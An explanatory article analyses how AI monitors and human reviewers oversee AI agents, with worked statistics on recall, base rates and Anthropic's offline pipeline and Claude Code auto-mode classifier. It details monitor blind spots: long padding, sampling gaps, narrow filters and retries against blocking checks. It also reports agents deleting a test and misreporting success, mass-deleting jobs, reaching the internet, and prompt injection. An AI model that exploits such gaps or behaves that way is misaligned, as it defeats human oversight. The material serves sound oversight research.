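# Who audits the automated monitor when AI systems supervise AI agents

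## How AI monitors, AI agents and human reviewers are arranged

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web, and using each result to choose its next step. A leading AI company may run tens of thousands of agents at once on its own computers, mostly to write software and do research. Agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised, and they do far more than people can read. Companies therefore have a second AI system, the monitor, read the record of the agents' actions and flag whatever looks harmful or unauthorised. People check a small share of the flags. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it is now typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another.

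A person who reviews an AI monitor's flags will see when it has flagged harmless work. But if the monitor passes something harmful, no one reviews it, so the mistake doesn't appear among the cases people read. The hard part of this arrangement is finding out how often that happens.

### More record than anyone can read

A transcript records the instructions, reasoning, actions and results of one agent session. Transcripts add up quickly. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 coordinated agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents ran for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one person working full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

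That run is an extreme case, but ordinary office work has the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input already accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, so anything more that a person must read before an agent can continue slows the work further.

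Old records can also be too numerous for any team of people to read. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search that found four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. In other cases, the record may be incomplete. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. Keeping and processing every reasoning step and every call to an outside tool becomes impractical, and the records are split among firms that don't share them.

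Human reviewers therefore see only a small fraction of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research estimate from company disclosures that human staff review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that its system had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 had gone to human reviewers, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

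### From the agent to the reviewer

In one of the 8,600 real coding sessions examined in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a coding agent was asked to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test and then said the tests were converted. A monitor is meant to detect this kind of behavior.

In the usual arrangement, that transcript goes to the monitor, which may flag the mismatch between the deletion and the announcement. Monitors also flag plenty of innocent work, so an automated filter, often another AI model, rereads the flagged transcripts and drops those that look harmless. The rest go to a human reviewer, who judges whether the behaviour is concerning and decides how to respond. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes pipelines of this type and identifies only two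 companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about theirs.

Running a rough check before a careful one also saves computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of safety classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. This method relies heavily on the light check, because anything it passes gets no further analysis from the classifiers.

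A monitor can check an action before or after it runs. A *blocking monitor* checks it before and can stop it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, uses the name "real-time failure detection" for systems that follow an agent as it works and either halt it or call in a person. Blocking can prevent damage, such as a harmful deletion, that would otherwise need repair. But the agent has to wait for each check, a false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and the monitor can use only what has happened so far. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that blocking monitors generally stop one action at a time, which leaves the agent free to look for another way to do the same thing at machine speed.

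An *offline monitor* reads the transcript after the actions have run. It doesn't slow the agent down, and it can see the outcome, which helps it detect misconduct spread over several innocent-looking steps. However, it can't prevent actions that have already finished. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent found a way to reach an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that.

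A company can use both. The two differ less on misses than they appear to, because an action that a blocking monitor wrongly allows runs just as it would with no monitor.

### Six measures of a monitoring system

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 sessions in a week, and 25 of those sessions contain something harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all activity that is harmful, is 2.5%.

*Coverage* is the share of agent activity that the monitor receives. Suppose it receives 800 of the 1,000 sessions because the other 200 ran on machines not connected to it. Coverage is then 80%, and if the harmful sessions are spread evenly, the monitor receives 20 of the 25. Real companies claim much higher coverage, though Pistillo and colleagues note that these claims have limits. For example, OpenAI reports monitoring "most" of its deployment settings.

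*Recall* is the share of harmful items a checker catches out of those it sees. The monitor flags 15 of the 20, so its recall is 75% and its miss rate is 25%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags, which is 39 of 780 sessions, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. Reviewers receive 54 flags, of which 15 are correct, so precision is 28%.

Finally, the reviewers read all 54 flags and recognise 12 of the 15 harmful sessions among them. *End-to-end recall* is the share of all harmful activity that reaches a reviewer and is recognised as harmful. Here it is 12 out of 25, or 48%, which is the product of the rates at the three stages (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80). Each stage catches at least three quarters of the harmful sessions that reach it, but together they miss more than half. Of the 13 missed sessions, the monitor never saw five and did not flag another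 five, and the reviewers dismissed three.

An 80% recall for human reviewers may be generous. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) cites an Anthropic trial in which users who had to approve an agent's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The figure does not carry over directly, because reviewing flags is a different job from clicking through prompts in the middle of other work, but it does show that human review cannot be treated as a guarantee.

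The invented base rate of 2.5% is close to a measured one. Zhang found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of sessions, and severe misreporting of success also in around 2%. Other definitions of harm give very different rates. In OpenAI's five months of monitoring, no real conversation reached the top severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per action. If each session has 200 actions and a bad session contains one bad action, a base rate of 2% per session is 0.01% per action.

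### A million actions, ten of them harmful

When harmful actions are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor checks every action with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, it would flag 9 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

It flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. The day's pile holds roughly 10,009 flags, and 9 of them are real. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is

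precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

and here it gives 0.09%. A person who reads 100 flags at random should expect to find 0.09 harmful actions. Put differently, that person will find at least one on about one day in twelve.

Computer security researchers met this problem long ago in intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in a computer's logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Recall has little effect on these percentages because nearly all the records are harmless, and the false positive rate applies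 to all of those. Axelsson worried that the operator would learn to ignore every alarm. Studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false, and in the million-action example 99.9% are false.

Hiring more human reviewers helps only a little. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) applies a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour to one large organisation's network traffic at 2011 volumes. If 0.37% of data packets raised false alarms, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. At 12 alerts an hour, reviewing the 10,009 flags here would take about 100 people a full working day, and reviewing the sample of 100 flags would take one person a day.

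Erbacher also found that researchers define "false alarm rate" in different ways. Some papers use it for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, some for the share of alarms that are false, and some for the share of attacks that the detector misses. For the monitor in this example, those three figures are 1%, 99.9% and 10%. Anyone reading a company's claim about its monitor's false alarm rate needs to know which definition the company used.

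The filter is the usual remedy. Suppose it removes 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 100 false flags and 8 true ones remain, so a single reviewer can read them all in a long day and see 8 harmful actions instead of 0.09. But the filter also removes one more harmful action, on average, which reduces recall from 90% for the monitor alone to 81% by the time flags reach the reviewer. GovAI complains that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person.

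### What reading the flags can't show

Compare two days at the same company, with the same million actions and the same false positive rate.

| | Day A | Day B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 90 |
| Monitor's recall | 90% | 10% |
| True flags | 9 | 9 |
| False flags | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 81 |

Reviewers could read every flag on both days without error and still be unable to tell the days apart, because reviewing flags measures precision and gives no information about misses.

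A company can truthfully report that nearly all the actions its monitor passed were harmless, even if the monitor does not work. On Day A, the share is 99.9999%, but a monitor that caught none of that day's ten harmful actions would still score 99.999%, because almost all actions are harmless. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

### Four ways to learn about misses

Information about misses has to come from somewhere other than the flags, and there are four places to get it.

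People can read a random sample of the unflagged pile, which is everything the monitor passed as harmless or never saw. This is the most direct method and requires no theory of what misconduct looks like, but it works only when misses are fairly common. In the week of 1,000 sessions, the unflagged pile holds 946 sessions, 10 of them harmful, so a sample of 100 should include about one harmful session. On Day A, the pile holds one harmful action among some 990,000, so a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. Lawyers who sample discarded documents have formulas for how large the sample must be.

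Testers can plant known bad transcripts in the traffic and count how many the whole review process catches. American airport security does this with fictitious weapons on the screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same across all agent activity and to include the human reviewers in the test. Planting transcripts avoids the problem of the low base rate, because the tester decides how many harmful items there are. But it measures recall only on what the tester thinks an attack looks like. GovAI warns that the results are meaningful only if the test attacks resemble real ones. Pistillo and colleagues add that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably makes detection look better than it is.

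A second reader can review the same transcripts without knowing the monitor's verdicts. If that reader finds 20 harmful sessions and the monitor flagged 15 of them, a fair estimate of the monitor's recall is 75%. The estimate depends on the reader and the monitor making mistakes independently. If the same trick fools both, the session is left out of the count and the monitor looks better than it is. A monitor may also notice misconduct and choose not to report it, and a second copy of the same model may make the same choice.

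Harm can also come to light when an employee complains or another company notices a break-in. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Such reports are strong evidence when they show that a monitor missed something, but much weaker evidence that a monitor works, because harm that nobody notices is never counted. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, but GovAI responds that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

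### Where the checking ends

Each of these methods adds a checker, which raises the question of who checks it. Reviewers check the monitor's flags, and planted tests could check the reviewers, although Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test that does. Someone then has to judge whether the planted attacks were realistic. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims, including that its monitors cover every internal setting, would detect an agent running out of control, and deserve trust. The proposal leaves open who would check the evaluators. It is also partly a case for Apollo Research's own line of work, since Apollo carries out such evaluations and Hobbhahn is one of the Apollo staff behind the *Handoff* report.

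The value of each further layer depends partly on what it reads. A layer that reads only what the monitor flagged can make the reviewers' workload manageable, but it can't catch what the monitor missed, and it usually dismisses a few of the harmful actions the monitor caught. A layer that reads everything can catch some of what the monitor missed, unless it makes the same mistakes. If two monitors each catch 90% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%. If they miss the same actions, together they still catch only 90%, even though the company is paying for both.

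## Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents

Anthropic is one of the two companies that have published anything about how they monitor their own agents, and in April 2026 it published figures for most stages of its monitoring pipeline. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a model used heavily by Anthropic's staff for coding and research and available to only a few outside customers. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low. It thought the model was unlikely to attempt serious harm, and that monitoring would probably produce evidence of any attempt. The published figures allow a rough check of the claim about monitoring.

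### Two monitors and a filter

An agent session is a series of exchanges. In each one, the model receives a prompt containing the instructions and the session so far. It then writes a completion, which may contain reasoning, a message to the user or an action such as running a command. Anthropic runs two offline monitors over these exchanges. In April, both were versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

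The *completion-only monitor* reads what the agent has just written, without the earlier history. It reads every completion with extended thinking (reasoning that the model writes out before it answers) from the most common agent scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools in a loop. From other sources, it reads 5% of the completions that have extended thinking and show signs of tool use.

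The *prompt+completion monitor* reads the history as well as the completion. It receives 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on a common scaffold takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also reviews whatever the completion-only monitor flagged.

Both monitors cover most internal users. Neither covers most evaluations, and neither covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards on practice tasks. Anthropic monitors reinforcement learning with a different system.

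Flags from each monitor go through a second-stage filter. A summarising tool then condenses the remaining flags and picks the most worrying cases for human researchers, who read roughly 50 trajectories (records of agent runs) a week. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic gives a figure of around 30 summaries a week, which may count only flags from the prompt+completion monitor.

That monitor flags about 1% of the ordinary internal traffic it reads, and the filter removes 95% of those flags. Of every 100,000 exchanges, about 1,000 are flagged and 50 remain after filtering. If each came from a different session, those 50 would be about as many trajectories as the researchers read in a week. A million exchanges in a week would leave 500 flags, and the summarising tool would have to leave out nine in ten. Anthropic doesn't publish the volume of traffic, so outsiders can't tell how selective the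 tool has to be. But if researchers keep reading about 50 trajectories a week while agents do more work, each remaining flag is less likely to be read by a person.

### The rates in August

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the same pipeline. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of the description in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, gives the sampling rates.

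| Internal traffic | Monitor | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, common agent scaffolds | Completion-only | All | All |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% | 5% |
| Exchanges with an action, common scaffolds | Prompt+completion | 25% | 25%, coding scaffolds |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt+completion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
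| All traffic | Prompt+completion | 0.02% | 0.02%, not consistently |

The percentages did not change. Anthropic upgraded the prompt+completion monitor to Claude Opus 4.8 and described the coverage more modestly, from "the majority of agentic usage" in April to "large amounts" of it in August. Anthropic also disclosed that it excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, though it logs most of that use. According to the security blog, roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the prompt+completion monitor at some point.

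thezvi objects to a further exclusion. The monitoring skips any step in which the agent calls no tool, on the theory that such a step can't be dangerous. An agent could plan in those steps, or work on persuading its user, and no monitor would read it. The blogger's remedy is to give every output some small random chance of a check, however harmless it looks.

These rates apply only to activity that the pipeline is connected to. In one incident from the August report, an agent outside offline monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company wrote that its earlier work had missed evaluations, where it had generally run automated reviews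 on a sample of transcripts after the fact. Deliberate searches can also miss activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan for unintended internet access that missed a whole set of transcripts, one of which recorded a break-in.

The sampling rates are also Anthropic's own figures. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the report and did not inspect the pipeline.

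### How a quarter of the actions can show most of a session

A 25% sample leaves much less than three quarters of agent activity unread in long sessions, because each prompt contains the session so far. A single prompt sampled near the end can show the monitor nearly everything that came before.

Suppose a session has ten actions, and each has an independent 25% chance of going to the monitor. The chance that none of them goes is 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times, or 5.6%. The monitor therefore reads at least part of the session with probability

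1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

This is how Anthropic can sample a quarter of the actions and still write that the monitor covers the majority of prompts from the most common scaffolds.

The 94% is generous, though, because it is the chance that the monitor reads some part of the session, which may not include the harmful action. If the harmful action is the first of the ten, any later reading will include it, so the chance of reading it is also 94%. If it is the fifth, there are six chances left, and the figure is 82%. If it is the last, the figure is 25%. The average over all ten positions is 72%. Scrutiny would be lowest for an agent that stopped right after doing its damage, or one with a short session. In a session of only two actions, the monitor has a 44% chance of reading anything.

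At the lower sampling rates, a session's length does little to ensure that any of it is read. If 0.2% of actions are sampled, a session of ten actions has a 2% chance that at least one is read, and a session of a hundred has an 18% chance.

The calculation also holds only if the monitor can still read the earlier part of the session. When a session gets too long for the model to take in, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compacts it, so later prompts may contain only a shortened version of what the agent did. Even when the original is available, the monitor has to notice one bad action in a very long text.

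### Recall on test attacks

Anthropic tested both monitors on transcripts that it knew to be bad. The completion-only monitor flagged all three models that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic. On SHADE-Arena, a test that gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, it flagged 96% of the conversations that Anthropic had picked for stealth.

The monitor did worse on synthetic reasoning, flagging 72% of single completions. Anthropic produced this reasoning by telling a model to play a misaligned character. In some of the misses, the character considered a harmful action and then decided against it, and Anthropic would like to catch some of those too.

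Anthropic changed the prompt+completion monitor while staff were already using Mythos Preview. An early version gave its verdict immediately, but its replacement writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Test | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts, reckless or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
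| SHADE-Arena, agent uses extended thinking | 94% | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent does not | 89% | 94% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 runs in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden task | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 transcripts | 90% | 87% |
| The same with 200,000 harmless tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| The same with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

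On most of the ordinary-length tests, the later version catches around nine in ten or more. It also flags about three times as much internal traffic, so some of the gain in recall comes with more work for the filter.

The seven real transcripts are the best match for what the pipeline is meant to catch, but they are too few to estimate recall precisely. The monitor caught five of them, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. The set may also overstate the monitor's recall. Anthropic writes that people or systems outside the pipeline "often" flagged transcripts of this kind, which implies that the pipeline itself supplied some of them.

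Added length lowers the monitor's recall the most. On MonitorBench Hard, a public set of difficult cases for monitors, placing 200,000 harmless tokens (very roughly 150,000 words) before the transcript cut the later version's recall from 87% to 63%. Adding another 200,000 after the transcript cut it to 32%. The effect was much smaller on Anthropic's own set of test transcripts, where the later version's recall was still 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens before the transcript.

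Anthropic considers the test with padding on both sides less realistic, because in practice the monitor reads a long session many times, and one of those readings is likely to come soon after the harmful action. This is reasonable for common scaffolds. At a 25% sampling rate, there is a 68% chance that the monitor reads the harmful exchange itself or one of the next three. In the other 32% of cases, the first reading comes later, when the monitor has to spot the action further back in the text, or not at all. The 94% from the sampling calculation and the roughly 90% from the ordinary tests therefore can't simply be combined, because many of the readings counted in the 94% are late ones, which may be harder.

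An outside tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the pipeline and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### Five planted transcripts and two real deletions

A flag from either monitor has no effect unless it gets through the filter. Anthropic ran one simple test of this in April. It took the five transcripts from an exercise in which its staff had posed as a misbehaving agent and added them to a day's traffic. Four of the five got through the second stage.

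This goes some way towards the kind of number that GovAI wanted from Anthropic, but five transcripts can't pin down a recall. The standard way to show the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. To find the lower end, look for the recall at which four or more successes out of five would happen only 2.5% of the time. With *p* for the true recall, that means solving

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025

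which gives *p* = 28%. At the upper end, four or fewer successes should happen only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025 and *p* is a little over 99%. The test is therefore compatible with a filter that loses almost nothing and with one that loses nearly three quarters of what it should keep. Five out of five would have left the lower end at 48%. A test with 100 planted transcripts and 80 successes would have narrowed the range to between 71% and 87%.

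Even that calculation treats the five as a random draw from the misconduct that matters, when in fact they came from a single exercise.

Two real incidents show what such a test can leave out. In both, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, apparently by mistake. The first stage flagged the exchanges, but neither incident got through the second. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter prioritized a short list of routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company, and accidental mass deletion isn't on that list. The deletions still clearly violated what the user wanted, and Anthropic would have liked the pipeline to surface them.

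The pipeline missed the deletions because its stages checked for different things. The monitors look for severe violations of user intent, at least in the August version that thezvi reproduces. A filter tuned to a narrower definition of harm will discard correct flags of that kind every time, and its score on planted attacks won't reveal the problem because those attacks fit the narrower definition. Anthropic must have heard about the deletions some other way, since the pipeline never showed them to a researcher. People notice when their jobs vanish, but they would be less likely to notice a subtle flaw in an experiment.

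The filter's performance can also change without anyone knowing. In April Anthropic disclosed that it regularly updated the filters without evaluating the effect on recall, and that it had not run even the five-transcript test on the filter for the completion-only monitor. According to thezvi, by August the second stage was cutting false positives about 185-fold, and in two cases it lost most of the true positives. April's removal of 95% of flags is a 20-fold cut. If the two figures are comparable, the filter had become about nine times stricter, which seems to have made it discard more true positives.

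### Multiplying the stages

With the filter as an extra stage, end-to-end recall is the product of four probabilities:

P(read) × P(flagged | read) × P(kept | read and flagged) × P(recognised | read, flagged and kept)

where the bar stands for "given". This is always true, whatever the stages are like, as long as each factor is measured only on the cases that got through the stages before it.

Anthropic has not published an end-to-end figure, so any total needs assumptions. Take 0.5 for coverage, which is close to the share of scaffold tokens that reach the prompt+completion monitor, 0.9 for the monitor, 0.8 for the filter and 0.9 for the researchers. All four values are assumed, and the last is no more than a guess. They give

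0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.32

Out of 100 harmful actions, the monitor never reads 50 and fails to flag another 5. The filter drops 9 and the researchers dismiss about 4, which leaves about 32.

End-to-end recall is very sensitive to the value assumed for the filter. It ranges from 11% to 40% when 0.8 is replaced with the two ends of the interval from the five planted transcripts. For the sort of attack in Anthropic's tests, these assumed values suggest that widening coverage would help more than improving the monitor. A perfect monitor would raise end-to-end recall only from 32% to 36%, while full coverage would double it to 65%.

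The conditions in the formula matter because the planted test may not have measured the filter alone. Anthropic's early monitor flagged four of the five transcripts that were later used for planting, and the later monitor flagged all five. Anthropic doesn't specify which version was running during the planted test. If it was the early one, the one failure could have happened at the monitor, and the filter may have kept everything it received. Entering 0.8 for the filter would then count that failure twice. If it was the later one, the filter dropped one transcript.

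An average detection rate can also obscure a much lower rate for subtle cases. Suppose half of all harmful transcripts are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags every blatant one and 80% of the subtle ones, and the filter keeps every blatant flag and 60% of the subtle ones. Overall, 74% of harmful transcripts are flagged and kept, but the figure is only 48% for the subtle half, which is where transcripts from a model trying to avoid notice would be.

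These losses lower any rate of misconduct measured by the pipeline. Anthropic reports that its offline pipeline found Mythos Preview being dishonest about working around an obstacle, or trying to make its actions harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million. If the pipeline recognised only 32% of such cases, the true ceiling would be about six in a million, which is still tiny. But this correction can't account for behaviour that the pipeline always misses. A random sample of the unflagged internal traffic would help with this, but Anthropic's account of its April evaluations doesn't include one. Its researchers did read some randomly chosen transcripts to check for collusion, but those came from training and testing.

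### Would a misbehaving model do it more than once?

Anthropic argues that imperfect recall may be enough because a model willing to attack would probably do so several times, and the pipeline needs to catch it only once. This argument applies only to damage that people can undo, since offline monitoring comes too late to prevent it.

The mathematics is in a footnote. Suppose the model meets *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

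*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

because any of the *n* opportunities could be the one it takes, and it must decline the rest. A single attack is the hardest pattern to catch, so Anthropic grants the model the value of *p* that makes it most likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = 1/*n*, or one attack on average. The chance of exactly one attack is then (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance of the alternative, which is either no attack or at least two, is

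1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹

With three opportunities this is 56%, and it approaches 63% as *n* grows. The footnote leaves out the leading "1 −", which would make the limit 37%. The percentages Anthropic quotes in the same sentence are correct, so the omission is a misprint and not an error in the argument.

However, the result is weaker than the claim it supports. Anthropic writes that the model would likely attack multiple times if it tried at least once, but the 63% includes the case in which the model never attacks. When *p* = 1/*n* and *n* is large, the chance of no attack is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%, so only 42% of models that attack at all do so again. Anthropic's claim is true only if the model is more inclined to attack. With an average of five attacks, 97% of the models that attack will do so at least twice, compared with only 5% when the average is 0.1.

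The weaker result still has some value because, under these assumptions, the chance of a single isolated attack can't rise much above 37% when there are many opportunities, however inclined the model is to attack. A real model is also unlikely to have exactly the inclination that maximizes this chance. Anthropic also makes an exception for an attack that alters the model's weights or prompts to discourage further attacks.

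The chance of detecting at least one of several attacks depends heavily on why the pipeline misses attacks. The table shows this chance in three situations, all with the assumed end-to-end recall of 32% and a model that repeats the same kind of attack. In the first results column, the pipeline has an independent 32% chance of catching each attempt. In the middle column, it never catches half of all kinds of attack and catches 65% of attempts of the other kinds. In the last column, it always catches some kinds and never catches the rest.

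| Attempts | Misses are independent | Blind to half of all kinds | Misses depend only on the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% | 32% |
| 5 | 86% | 50% | 32% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 32% |

All three pipelines would get the same score on a test with one attempt of each kind. Ten attempts make detection almost certain for one pipeline but don't raise the chance of detection for another.

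The real pipeline has some systematic misses. Mythos Preview mass-deleted jobs twice, and the filter dropped both incidents, probably for the same reason. Coverage can also fail systematically. If an agent always works for a user whose activity the monitors don't read, all its attempts go unread, and a company-wide average conceals this. thezvi adds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour in its models, and that the early signs of something worse might not look different enough to stand out. After catching an attempt, Anthropic would still have to find the cause and fix it, and it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations do either.

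Anthropic knows that its monitoring has gaps a sufficiently aware AI could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch it off. It argues that these weaknesses act more like a fixed reduction in recall than a hole the model would reliably exploit. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none named the real ones. If the models answered frankly, this supports treating the misses as accidental for now. An agent could still fall into the same gap repeatedly by accident, as happened with the deletions. Anthropic acknowledges that the defence also depends on secrecy, and would be weaker against a model whose training data someone had seeded with instructions for evading the monitors.

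## Claude Code's automatic approval of agent actions

Besides its offline monitors, Anthropic has built a blocking monitor into Claude Code. In *auto mode*, this monitor judges many of the agent's actions before they run, a job that used to belong to the user. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. The company worried about approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. By late November, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation.

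### From a proposed action to a verdict

If a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing software test, the agent might read some files, edit one and run a command to see whether the test passes. Auto mode treats these steps differently.

The agent can generally read and search without a check, because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because a developer can review and reverse those edits later with version control. Users can write rules that allow other actions in advance, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

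Nearly everything else goes to the *classifier*, a second AI model. This includes most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), requests to websites and changes to files outside the project. In March the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by late November the default was Claude Sonnet 5.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the quick answer is to block, the model reads the same text again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

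When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Unattended runs usually have no user to ask, and in March Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the Anthropic documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

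Repeated attempts can help an offline monitor, but for a blocking monitor, each attempt is another chance for the harm to get through. Take a miss rate of 17%, which is the figure Anthropic measured in March, and suppose that misses are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.83³ = 43%

The classifier will probably judge near-identical commands the same way, which would make the true figure lower. But an agent looking for another route to the same goal will vary its commands more than that.

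### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

Claude Code removes the agent's own messages from what the classifier reads, because Anthropic wants the classifier to judge what the agent does and ignore how the agent justifies it. Otherwise, an agent about to delete files could write that the user had already approved the deletion, or that the files were its own, and the classifier might accept the claim.

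Claude Code also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input. Outsiders can hide instructions in these results to take control of an agent, an attack called *prompt injection*. A separate check scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier receives little more than the user's messages and the text of the agent's actions.

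Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier could also read the agent's messages and the results, it did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When it could read only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This design leaves the classifier without some useful facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. By August, Anthropic had found a way to supply some facts without relying on what the agent says. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

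### The March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its staff's agents, on real overeager actions, and on invented attempts to send data outside the company.

| Test | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

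The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks. It also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, so recall falls at each stage, as it does in the offline pipeline.

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 250 checked actions is

1 − 0.996²⁵⁰ = 63%

This usually requires no more than a retry. With the first stage alone, those 250 actions would produce about 21 false blocks, enough to reach the limit of 20 and bring back the permission requests.

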